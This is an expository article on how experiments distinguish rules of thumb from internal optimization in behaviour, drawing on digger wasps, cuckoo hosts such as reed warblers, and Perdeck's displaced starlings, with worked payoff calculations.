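# Experiments that tell rules of thumb from internal optimization in animals, people and trained AI systems

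## How a rule of thumb and an optimizer can produce the same behaviour

When an animal, a person or a trained AI system behaves in a way that suits its circumstances well, the behaviour may come from internal optimization or from a rule of thumb. In internal optimization, the subject represents the possible outcomes, puts a value on each, and selects the best at the time of choice. A rule of thumb, which psychologists usually call a heuristic, is a simple procedure that maps a few cues to an action without comparing the consequences of the alternatives. A cue is an observable feature that usually accompanies a good outcome but is not itself that outcome. The true payoff is what the behaviour serves to secure, such as surviving offspring, energy, money, or the result that an AI system's designers intended.

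A female moth can find a mate by following a simple rule. She heads upwind whenever the concentration of male scent exceeds a threshold. When she loses the plume, she casts back and forth across the wind in widening sweeps until she meets it again. Nothing in this procedure requires her to represent where the male is. The ant *Leptothorax albipennis* also uses a simple rule to measure a prospective nest. It wanders around the cavity for a fixed period, laying a scent trail, then leaves, comes back, and wanders again. The rate at which it crosses its old trail indicates the nest's size, since halving the area should double the crossings. In nests of half the area, the measured rate was 1.96 times as high. Both examples come from *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005), in which a behavioural ecologist and a psychologist compare their fields' knowledge of such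 procedures.

A record of what the moth or the ant does in each situation describes its policy, the mapping from situations to actions. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that such a record can rule out some candidate mechanisms but cannot single one out, because many mechanisms generate the same policy. Sometimes the best policy is also very simple to carry out. Iwasa and colleagues showed in 1981 that when food items are scattered at random across patches, a forager does best to spend the same fixed time in every patch, however much it finds there. An animal with a crude internal timer would leave at the same moment as one that worked through the probabilities.

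### Optimal, as if optimizing, and optimizing

Three claims are easy to confuse: that behaviour is optimal, that an observer can describe it as if it maximized something, and that the subject computes a maximum.

Optimality concerns results. A policy is optimal if no other available policy would bring in more of the true payoff, which makes sense only for a specified environment and currency, the quantity that the model assumes the animal maximizes. Counting an animal's offspring would take its whole lifetime, so biologists usually pick a stand-in. *Rational Choice Behavior* (Bateson, 2010) gives net energy gained per unit of time as the common choice, but suggests the chance of surviving the night for a small bird in winter, and energy gained per unit of energy spent for a bee deciding how much nectar to carry. A policy that is optimal in one currency can be poor in another.

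The "as if" claim is about consistency. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent in the way that maximizing would make them; for instance, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A simple rule can meet this standard. A bird that always takes red berries over blue and blue over green behaves exactly as if it maximized redness, yet it may starve if the red berries are the least nourishing. Conversely, an animal that now and then tries a poorer food source looks inconsistent but may be sensibly finding out what is there. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Alex Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

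Only the last claim is about mechanism. Researchers cannot observe the mechanism directly in behaviour, so they have to infer it. Bateson calls this extremely difficult, because simple rules and learned associations can often explain behaviour that looks like reasoning.

In *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists*, a reply to their commentators, Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) complain that "optimize" can refer to either a result or a process. A search procedure that climbs towards better options can get stuck on a minor peak, so an optimizing process can produce poor behaviour. A rule of thumb can also produce excellent behaviour. In their example, a bee switches to another species of flower after meeting a set number of empty flowers in a row. A lone bee following this rule feeds poorly because it divides its visits in proportion to the rewards. When many bees compete, the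 same rule spreads them out so that none could do better elsewhere, and the group reaches this optimal result without any bee computing it.

Many behavioural ecologists treat the mechanism as a black box and bet that natural selection has produced rules good enough to mimic the optimum. This often works for their purposes, partly because a small departure from the optimum may reduce fitness too little for anyone to detect. But the more closely a rule mimics the optimum, the harder it is to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal is following a rule or optimizing.

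### Three cues and two sets of weights

Suppose a subject chooses between two options, each with three yes/no cues. A "yes" adds 4 to an option's true payoff on the first cue, 2 on the second, and 1 on the third. An optimizer adds up each option's payoff and picks the higher total. A rule of thumb goes through the cues in order, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option with the "yes". Psychologists call this rule Take The Best when the cues are ordered from most to least reliable.

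The two methods always agree because the later cues together cannot outweigh the one that decided the choice, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. In general, if the options first differ on a cue with weight *w*, the rule matches the sum whenever *w* exceeds the total of the weights after it. Environments with this structure are called "non-compensatory".

The weights are now 3, 2 and 2. The table lists all eight possible options in the order the rule ranks them, best first.

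| First, second, third cue | Payoff with weights 4, 2, 1 | Payoff with weights 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 7 | 7 |
| yes, yes, no | 6 | 5 |
| yes, no, yes | 5 | 5 |
| yes, no, no | 4 | 3 |
| no, yes, yes | 3 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 0 |

The values in the middle column fall steadily, so the rule is never wrong in the first environment. The right-hand column, for the second environment, has one reversal. An option with only the first cue is worth 3 and an option with only the other two is worth 4, so the rule picks the worse one. Only data from the second environment can therefore distinguish the rule from the weighted sum, no matter how much data is collected from the first.

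Even there, few choices can tell the two methods apart. Eight options make 28 pairs, and the methods agree on 25 of them. On two more, the sum is tied and gives no preference, but the rule still picks a side. The methods favour opposite options on only one pair. If subjects follow their method nine times out of ten, each choice on that pair shifts the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of nine. A thousand choices on the 25 pairs where the methods agree would not shift the odds at all.

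Choosing the option worth 4 on the critical pair does not show that a subject weighs the cues. The subject might just count them and choose the option with more "yes" answers, which is also a rule of thumb. With these weights, counting never picks the worse option. It differs from the weighted sum only when the counts are equal, for example between an option with the first cue alone (3) and one with the second cue alone (2), where counting gives no preference. The critical pair can therefore refute one particular rule, but refuting the next one takes another pair.

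Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that many of the 20 real-world data sets on which their research group compared such rules tend towards the non-compensatory structure, so this is less contrived than it may look. They also describe an example in which the ambiguity mattered. Dhami (2003) fitted a short decision tree to the bail decisions of London magistrates. The tree stops at the first cue that settles the case, and it typically predicted 85 to 92 per cent of decisions not used in the fitting. The magistrates described their decisions completely differently, saying that they weighed many more considerations, in line with the Bail Act. They may have been using the tree without knowing it, but a rival rule that uses all the cues also predicted the decisions well, so the outcomes alone could not show which information the magistrates had used.

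One way to tell a rule of thumb from an optimizer is to watch how a choice is made instead of which choice is made. Experimenters can hide each cue behind a button on a computer screen and record which ones a person opens, in what order, and when the search stops. When the information is already in the person's head, experimenters can measure how long the answer takes. For example, when people compare two-digit numbers, the second digits affect how long they take even when the first digits differ. This counts against the rule of using the second digits only when the first digits tie. These methods are seldom possible with animals, so experimenters mostly change the situation and see whether the choice changes.

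### Four ways of changing the situation

Experimenters can falsify a cue so that it no longer predicts the payoff. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen placed a ring of fir cones around the burrow of a digger wasp, *Philanthus triangulum*, and moved the cones while she was away, which showed that these wasps use such landmarks to find their way home. Moving the cones creates a cue-payoff conflict, in which the cue favours one action and the true payoff favours another. Falsifying a cue is a good way to learn what information a subject uses, but it gives weaker evidence about how the subject uses it. A perfectly rational wasp with no better guide would also trust the cones, so her mistake in following them could come from a rule of thumb or from a calculation based on bad information. To help tell these apart, the experimenter has to leave the subject other evidence that the cue is false and see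 whether the subject takes it into account.

Revaluation changes the value of an outcome without changing the cues. Suppose a person learns that one button delivers crisps and another chocolate, eats chocolate to the point of disgust, and then faces the buttons again. If they choose by looking ahead to the outcome, they should avoid the chocolate button at once, but if they repeat whatever was rewarded before, they should keep pressing it, at least until the next unwanted chocolate arrives. The test therefore has to come before the subject can learn from the new outcome.

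In a displacement, the experimenter moves the subject, or simulates a move, so that its usual response no longer leads to its usual goal. As with the changed weights in the table, a rule that worked in the old surroundings gives a wrong answer in the new ones, while a subject that can work out the consequences may correct for the change. Relearning complicates this test too, because late choices reflect what the subject has learned during the test and may not show the strategy it started with. Rieskamp and Otto had people judge for about an hour which of two firms was more creditworthy, with feedback after every answer. The estimated use of Take The Best rose from under 30 per cent to about 70 per cent in an environment that suited it, and fell in one that suited weighing all the cues.

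Experimenters can also add or remove options. If a subject assigns each option an absolute utility, a value that does not depend on what else is on offer, adding a poor third option should not change its preference between the first two. Bateson describes a striking failure of this test, in which an option is chosen more often because a new rival has appeared. A chooser with fixed values cannot show this pattern, but a rule of thumb need not show it either. The rule in the table ranks all eight options in one fixed order, so it would pass the test while still preferring 3 to 4. The test detects choosers whose valuation of an option depends on the alternatives.

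An intervention can tell two hypotheses apart only if they predict different choices under it. The experimenter therefore has to spell out beforehand what the optimizer would do, including what it could know and what downsides its actions would have. Researchers often skip this step because they assume that anything clever would avoid the odd-looking behaviour.

### The digger wasp at her burrow

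The most famous experiment of this kind was flawed, and so was the retelling. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket for her larvae to eat, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years.

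Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that a wasp rechecked its burrow each of the forty times he moved its cricket. On the same pages, Fabre reported that wasps from another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, while a third group kept repeating the visit. George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested an American species. Their wasp stopped making the extra visit after they had moved its prey four times on two of the days, and seven times on another. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, mentions the Peckhams' result immediately after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

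Later observers counted almost every number of repetitions in between. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty from *Ammophila adriaansei*, a relative that hunts caterpillars, and Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from *Ammophila sabulosa*. The most careful test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to 15 different places in random order, then put it back where the wasp had left it. The wasps always drew it in from there, which shows that they were still willing to finish. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed stuck and five broke out. An experimenter who tested only one wasp from this population could have concluded either that the wasps get stuck in the loop or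 that they break out of it.

Replication of this sort addresses the claim that all the wasps behave alike, but does not explain why some repeat the visit. For that, we also need to know what an optimizer would do. Brockmann thought the repetition almost certainly adaptive, since prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites are another reason to check the burrow. If a visit takes little effort and a jammed or infested burrow does serious harm, a wasp that weighed the consequences might well go down again each time, and ten repetitions would not be evidence against optimization.

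The same kind of animal is flexible in some of its behaviour. Baerends swapped the contents of artificial nests and found that *A. adriaansei*, which tends several nests at once, adjusts how many caterpillars it brings according to what it found on a single inspection, and that the effects last into the next day.

Teschner also noticed that some wasps may repeat the visit because they use it to turn round, and skipping it would mean learning a new manoeuvre. Some of his *A. sabulosa* turned inside the burrow and others turned above ground, but both kinds repeated the visit and stopped after three or four displacements. In this species at least, the need to turn round cannot be the whole reason for the repeated visits.

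## Birds that accept cuckoo eggs and feed cuckoo chicks

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, and leave the hosts to raise the young. An egg or begging chick in a bird's nest is usually the bird's own offspring. A parasite makes these cues false, which creates a cue-payoff conflict in nature. The result is similar to the test Brockmann set up by moving the wasps' prey.

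Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes how the common cuckoo, *Cuculus canorus*, gets other birds to raise its chicks. The female visits the nest while the host is still laying, removes one egg and lays her own in its place, in under ten seconds. Her egg hatches first. Within hours the blind, naked chick pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts, often reed warblers, then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks outside it, while it grows to six times their weight.

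The claim that the warblers follow a blind rule, such as "feed whatever is in the nest", needs different evidence from the claim that accepting the cuckoo is a mistake, because the first is about mechanism and the second is about payoffs.

### How one chick gets the food of a whole brood

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they bring to an average brood of their own. The chick is large, has a bright red mouth and calls very fast, and any of these traits might explain why they bring it so much.

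Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, tested the effects of a chick's size and its calls separately. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The parents accepted these chicks but fed them at roughly the rate for one warbler chick, so large size alone did not bring a cuckoo's share of food. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush about once, a whole warbler brood about 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo about 5.6 times. When a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the parents fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Playing the calls of one warbler chick at ordinary nests did not increase feeding, so the extra noise of a loudspeaker cannot explain the result.

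Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers combine two cues, the area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of calling, which together indicate the chicks' needs more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo has only one mouth to show, which is too little for the food it needs, so it compensates by calling even faster than a whole brood.

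With their own chicks, the parents respond much as a well-informed optimizer would, but a simple rule that adds the two cues together would produce the same feeding. The cuckoo chick helps to separate these possibilities because the parents could tell that its calls are misleading. They see only one chick, and one warbler chick cannot make that much noise. A parent that inferred the source of the calls would notice the mismatch. The warblers' feeding gives no sign that they notice it, which favours the rule.

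Biologists once often supposed that the cuckoo chick's red mouth was a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that produces a stronger response than the natural cue itself. Gerard Baerends and Rudi Drent made such a stimulus for herring gulls, a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than a real one, which the gulls preferred to their own. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the idea by reddening the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others in the same nest. Reddening the mouths of whole reed warbler broods had no effect either. Noble and colleagues allow that mouth colour may matter in other conditions, but redness did not explain the feeding in these three hosts.

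Exaggerated begging calls do not work on every host either. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, published in July 2025, reports that such calls reduced care in a host that the parasite seldom uses. Cowbirds are American parasites whose chicks usually grow up beside the host's own. Dearborn and Lichtenstein's review, *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, reports that cowbird chicks compete well for food in the nests of small hosts and badly in the nests of large ones. Some cowbird chicks flutter their wings when they beg, but indigo buntings seemed to ignore this.

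### Why hosts seldom reject a strange chick

Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. In 1993 Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognize chicks, as hosts learn to recognize their eggs, could go badly wrong. If hosts learned what their chicks look like from their first brood, a pair with a cuckoo in that brood would see only the cuckoo, because the cuckoo chick throws out everything else in the nest. The pair would then accept cuckoos and reject their own young for the rest of their lives, an error biologists call misimprinting.

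A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a bird breeds *n* times, each attempt has a chance *p* of a cuckoo, and a brood without a cuckoo is worth *V*. A bird that accepts every chick can expect *n*(1 − *p*)*V* over its life. A bird that learns from its first brood gets nothing, ever, if that brood contains a cuckoo. Otherwise it gets *V* from the first brood and, on average, (1 − *p*)*V* + *ps* from each later one, where *s* is what it salvages by rejecting a cuckoo chick. Subtracting one lifetime total from the other gives the learner's advantage:

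(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)*p*(*s* − *V*)

This is positive only if *s* is greater than *V*, so rejecting a cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than raising an undisturbed brood. By then the host's own eggs are gone, and it can at most start again. Accepting every chick therefore does better than this kind of learning, however common cuckoos are.

The argument does not apply when the parasite grows up beside the host's chicks, because a first-time parent whose nest was parasitized would learn to accept both kinds and would not reject its own. Davies notes that parasitic chicks more often resemble the host's young in species where the two grow up together, as expected if those hosts discriminate between chicks.

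Lotem's calculation compares accepting everything with learning from the first brood. A host might also reject cuckoos using cues it does not have to learn from that brood. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner found in 2003 that the superb fairy-wren of Australia rejects cuckoo chicks. It does so in 40 per cent of nests with a cuckoo chick, according to a University of Cambridge research page. The female stops feeding the chick and starts building a new nest. She usually raises three or four chicks, so she responds to a chick being alone, and she is more likely to reject it if its call sounds wrong. Females get better at rejecting cuckoos as they gain experience with their own young.

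Some reed warblers can defend themselves against cuckoos without recognizing them. At a site in the Czech Republic, the hosts deserted 15.8 per cent of 57 cuckoo chicks. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, tested whether parents desert because they are exhausted, because there is only one chick, or because feeding has gone on too long. He swapped warbler broods of different ages between nests, using both broods of four and single chicks, so that some parents had to feed chicks for four or five days longer than usual and others for fewer days. If exhaustion is the cause, parents should desert broods of four most often when feeding is prolonged. If the cause is having only one chick, they should desert single chicks even when feeding is not prolonged.

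When care was prolonged, the parents deserted 3 of 13 broods of four and 3 of 14 single chicks. They deserted none of the 78 other nests. This suggests that the duration of care triggers desertion. Warbler chicks normally leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, and cuckoos need at least 17, so a limit on feeding time can lead parents to desert cuckoos but not their own young.

Six desertions is a small number, but Grim stopped there because the deserted nestlings were starving. He also considered whether the parents were reacting to chicks that suddenly looked younger, but they typically deserted three to six days after the swap, and an equally sudden change to older chicks caused no desertions. The deserted chicks were warblers that had developed normally after the swap and were only days from leaving, so a parent that judged them by their condition had good reason to keep caring for them. In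 this test, the birds that reject chicks seem to follow a crude rule, rather than the birds that accept them. Like Brockmann's wasps, the warblers differed from one another, and most parents did not desert even when Grim prolonged their work.

### When rejecting an egg pays

A host that removes a cuckoo egg in time can save the rest of its clutch. In the 1980s Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into reed warbler nests to find out what makes the birds reject an egg. The warblers rejected eggs unlike their own at 69 per cent of nests, but accepted 97 per cent of models that resembled their own and 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs. They rejected even matching models that appeared before they had started laying. They also rejected matching models more often at dawn, when warblers lay, than in the afternoon, when cuckoos do. An extra egg in the clutch did not affect rejection.

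Accepting a good copy can be sensible because a bird that tries to remove it may throw out one of its own eggs instead. Let *p* be the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo egg. If it does, rejecting saves *B* young on average. If it does not, rejecting costs *C* young through mistakes. Rejecting therefore pays when the expected saving is greater than the expected loss:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Solving for *p* gives *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 2 and *C* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. A host should reject when the chance of a cuckoo egg is more than one in five, and accept otherwise.

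Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik estimated the payoffs for reed warblers in 1996. A full clutch has four eggs. In a nest with a cuckoo egg, three of the warbler's own are left. A warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time and raises none of its own young. Otherwise it removes the cuckoo egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75. For a nest without a cuckoo egg, the researchers assumed that a warbler makes mistakes at the same rate and loses 1.2 eggs with each one.

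| | Warbler accepts | Warbler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo egg | 4 | 3.6 |
| Cuckoo egg | 0 | 1.75 |

Here *B* is 1.75 and *C* is 0.4, which gives a threshold of 19 per cent, close to the simpler example. This figure, the bottom of the range, is sensitive to its inputs. The payoff of 3.6 is rounded from 3.64, and without the rounding the threshold is 17 per cent. If the warblers made mistakes half as often, it would be about 8 per cent.

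At the Cambridgeshire study sites, cuckoos parasitized 22 per cent of nests in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, compared with an average of 6 per cent for Britain. These rates mostly fall below the threshold, which fits the warblers' acceptance of good copies of their eggs, although a threshold of 8 per cent would have favoured rejection in both years.

The threshold also predicts that warblers should change their behaviour when they have reason to think a cuckoo has visited. When Davies and Brooke put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of good copies rose to 56 per cent. If every cuckoo visit meant a cuckoo egg, the warblers should have rejected every time. Davies points out that cuckoos sometimes visit only to inspect, which can lower the correct value of *p*, but rejecting is still the better choice if more than about one visit in five ends with an egg. Identical optimizers with the same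 information would all have rejected or all have accepted. The warblers therefore probably differ in their estimates or error rates, or a cuckoo sighting simply makes each bird more likely to reject.

Warblers also adjust their rejection of eggs over longer periods. At Wicken Fen, parasitism fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997, and the share of nests where warblers rejected eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies and his colleagues calculated that rejection fell too fast for genetic change, so individual birds must have adjusted. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* also attributes differences between populations to individual flexibility, because warblers from populations that reject many eggs and from those that reject few seem about equally good at recognizing a foreign egg.

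Recent field experiments have found this flexibility in some hosts but not others. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, rejected 93.3 per cent of white eggs from another species but only 5.56 per cent of blue model eggs. Rejecting a white egg changed how they treated a blue one added later. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (Jiang, Liang and Zhang, 2025) compared azure-winged magpies before and after the cuckoos arrived for the season and found no significant difference in egg rejection.

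The warblers' flexibility is evidence against a fixed rule of accepting any egg that looks roughly right, but it does not show that they estimate *p* and compare payoffs. A rule such as "be fussier about eggs after seeing a cuckoo" would produce the same rise in rejection with the stuffed cuckoo. It might also produce the decline at Wicken Fen, since fewer cuckoos means fewer sightings. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could change *B* or *C* while keeping the number of sightings the same. This should change an optimizer's behavior but not that of a bird following the simple rule.

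### Accepting an egg that looks nothing like one's own

Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for why the dunnock, one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, accepts cuckoo eggs. Its own eggs are plain turquoise, while the cuckoo eggs in its nest are pale brown with dense spots.

A bird that accepts a foreign egg may still recognize it as foreign. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, published in May 2026, found that how often a host inspects its eggs predicts whether it recognizes a foreign egg, but not whether it throws the egg out. Hosts with thin or small bills may be unable to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest.

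A host can recognise a foreign egg by looking for the odd one out or by comparing each egg with a memory of its own. Moskát, Bán and colleagues, in *Discordancy or template-based recognition?*, found that great reed warblers do both, and the birds in their experiments rejected 13 per cent of their own eggs. In Zambia, researchers swapped single eggs between nests of the same species, using 355 nests across four host species of the cuckoo finch. They concluded in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) that having distinct types of egg within a species can reduce the hosts' mistakes. A young bird with a foreign egg in its first clutch may learn it as one of its own and accept such eggs afterwards, which may be why young birds accept odd eggs more often than older birds.

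Another possibility is evolutionary lag, meaning that acceptance is a mistake that natural selection has not had time to correct. The best evidence comes from the brown-headed cowbird, which spread across North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests. Hosoi and Rothstein compared its old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with forest species that it has only recently reached. The old hosts reject cowbird eggs more often, and they are the only group in which rejection rises with the harm a cowbird does to the brood, as expected if adaptation takes time.

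Evolutionary lag is compatible with a blind rule, since it explains why an inherited rule would be out of date. The risks of recognition errors and misimprinting make acceptance the better policy for some hosts, so for them it is not a mistake. This does not show how those hosts decide, since a blind rule and a careful calculation would both lead to acceptance.

### Accepting an egg under threat

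In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that parasites might punish hosts that reject their eggs by destroying the nest. Suppose a host raises *A* of its own young if it accepts and *R* if it rejects and escapes punishment. If punishment has a probability *q* and leaves the host with *V* from a second attempt, accepting pays when

*A* > (1 − *q*)*R* + *qV*

*A* is zero for hosts of the common cuckoo, so the condition cannot hold, and Davies doubts that the idea works for them. It could work where some of the host's young survive beside the parasite. In 1995, Soler and colleagues reported experimental evidence for it from magpies that raise great spotted cuckoo chicks.

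Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested whether brown-headed cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed. They took cowbird eggs out of some warbler nests and left them in others, using nearly 200 nests according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wiseguys with Wings*. Raiders later ransacked 56 per cent of the nests from which the researchers had removed an egg, according to press coverage quoted in Lott's *Incentives matter even among birds* (2007). When the researchers kept cowbirds out, no nests were damaged, which suggests that cowbirds were responsible. Cowbirds also laid in 85 per cent of the rebuilt nests, according to Mongabay's *Birds exhibit mafia-like behavior as nest enforcers* (2007), so *V* is low too. Warblers whose nests kept the cowbird egg raised more of their own young.

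Because the researchers removed the eggs, the experiment measured how cowbirds respond and did not test why warblers accept. A warbler that accepts every egg avoids punishment without representing any threat. But the theory does require hosts whose behaviour can change. An early objection was that punishment takes effort and cannot bring back the parasite's lost chick. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014) answers this objection with a model in which hosts adjust their behaviour, so punishment benefits the parasite's later young. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) extends this to populations that also contain "farming" parasites, which destroy nests that are too far along to parasitize so that the hosts will start again.

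Farming complicates the evidence for retaliation, because a cowbird that destroys any nest without its own egg would appear to punish rejection. Hoover and Robinson found that cowbirds damaged 20 per cent of the accessible nests they had not parasitized and 56 per cent of nests from which their egg had been removed, which suggests retaliation on top of farming. But a cowbird has already found every nest in which it laid and may not have found all the others, which could explain part of the gap. Later studies support farming. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* (2024) documents it on film, and *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (2026) describes hawk-cuckoos removing nestlings of two host species without eating them. The field evidence for retaliation is weaker. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (2022) reports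 no support for it in another long-running record of a host that accepts brown-headed cowbird eggs.

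## Displaced starlings and pigeons with a shifted clock

In its first autumn, a young starling from the Baltic region flies to a wintering ground it has never seen, such as England. It may know only which way to fly and for how long, or it may know where it is going. On the usual route, either kind of knowledge produces the same journey. With an artificial agent, it is often easier to tell the two apart by moving the goal. A wintering ground can't be moved, so the Dutch biologist Albert Perdeck caught starlings on migration and released them hundreds of kilometres away.

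### Two predictions for a starling in Switzerland

*Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Starlings* (Perdeck, 1958) compares two hypotheses. A bird with "one-direction orientation", now usually called vector navigation, holds a compass direction until its travelling time is up, wherever that takes it. A bird with "true goal orientation" works out where it is relative to its destination and heads there. Vector navigation is a rule of thumb that needs only a compass and a calendar, while goal orientation also needs something that works as a map.

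Suppose a starling near The Hague would normally fly 450 km on a bearing of 230°, roughly south-west, where bearings run clockwise from north. This takes it 345 km west and 289 km south. An aeroplane instead carries it about 600 km south-south-east to Switzerland, which is 230 km east and 554 km south of The Hague. If it follows its usual direction and distance from there, it ends up in southern France. To reach its original destination, it has to make up for the flight as well:

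- West: 345 + 230 = 575 km
- North: 554 − 289 = 265 km

This journey is about 630 km on a bearing of 295°, between west and north-west, so the two hypotheses predict courses 65° apart.

### What the young and the adult starlings did

In October and November of 1948 to 1957, Perdeck's team caught migrating starlings in the dunes near The Hague and flew them to Basel, Zürich or Geneva. They released 7,460 juveniles (birds in their first autumn) and 3,787 adults, usually within a day of capture. Each bird wore a numbered ring, and the results depended on people finding the birds and reporting the rings. In *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024) digitized and reanalysed the paper records. They count 258 juvenile and 101 adult recoveries from Switzerland, but mistakenly give 11,247, the total for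 both ages, as the number of juveniles.

Juveniles released in the Netherlands for comparison flew on a mean bearing of 220°. The juveniles released in Switzerland flew at 237° and reached southern France and northern Spain. Adults recovered in winter had flown at 293°, towards the region where they had presumably spent the previous winter. This is close to the 295° of the worked example, but with only 12 recoveries the match is less precise than it looks, and the confidence interval runs from 263° to 310°.

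The adults took time to correct their course. Another 12 adults, recovered in October and November, had flown at 211°, much like the juveniles. Pot and colleagues infer that adults kept to their usual direction for up to several weeks before turning towards their old wintering grounds. An experimenter looking only at the autumn recoveries would have concluded that adults also follow a fixed direction.

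Between 1959 and 1962, Perdeck's team released another 2,703 juveniles and 885 adults at Barcelona. The juveniles again flew between south-west and west, at 246°. The adults recovered in winter, of which there were only five, had flown at a mean of 287°. This is about halfway between the usual direction and a direct course to northern France or southern England, which would be close to north-north-west. Pot and colleagues still count it as a correction.

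Experienced birds do not always correct for displacement, either. Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025), in *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, describe an older experiment in which researchers moved 507 hooded crows 750 km west during spring migration. Neither the young nor the adult crows corrected for the move, and they settled in an area parallel to their normal breeding range.

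### When a young starling stops

A bird that migrates in a fixed direction also needs some way to determine where to stop. Perdeck (1964), in *An experiment on the ending of autumn migration in starlings*, used the Barcelona releases to test whether juveniles stop after a certain time or when they reach a good place. The Ebro valley, a favourite wintering area for starlings, begins about 150 km south-west of Barcelona, while Switzerland is a poor wintering area. Perdeck compared birds caught before 24 October, which were still in the first half of their migration, with birds caught later, which had nearly finished. The table shows how far juveniles had travelled from their release site when they were recovered in December and January.

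| Release site | Early migrants: mean distance | Within 300 km | Late migrants: mean distance | Within 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 450 km | 36% | 290 km | 64% |
| Barcelona | 480 km | 44% | 80 km | 100% |
| Switzerland | 700 km | 14% | 720 km | 6% |

Early migrants released at Barcelona flew about as far as those released at home, and many passed the Ebro valley and reached south-western Spain. Late migrants released there stopped almost immediately. Both groups released in Switzerland flew on for about 700 km. Perdeck concluded that a good area does not stop a young starling until it has been migrating for some time, and that poor surroundings can keep it going for longer than usual.

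The Barcelona figures come from only 16 early and 13 late birds. Perdeck discarded 15 other recoveries because their dates or places were unknown. Professional bird catchers in Spain travelled around the country, mixed up rings from different regions, and reported them months later.

A rule such as "fly this way for some weeks, then stop at the next good place" would produce these results. Because it responds to the surroundings, it copes with displacement better than a rule to fly a fixed distance would, but it does not require the bird to know where its population winters.

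Perdeck then tested the journey home. In February and March of 1964 to 1971, his team caught about 3,400 first-winter starlings in the Netherlands and released them in Zürich or at nearby Radolfzell in Germany. The birds corrected for the move and headed for their breeding areas, as adults do. The ringing station's annual report, *Jaarverslag van het Vogeltrekstation over 1962* (1963), had already noted that starlings flown out as young birds returned to their population's breeding area by the breeding season. Juveniles can therefore head for a goal if they have been there before.

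### Where the young birds get their direction

Perdeck's results show that juveniles keep to a direction, but not how they acquired it. Perdeck wrote only of a "preferred direction", but from the mid-1970s biologists increasingly cited the experiment as proof that the direction is innate. In 2020, Dutch migration researchers reviewed 89 papers that cited the 1958 study and found that 53 linked it to innate orientation.

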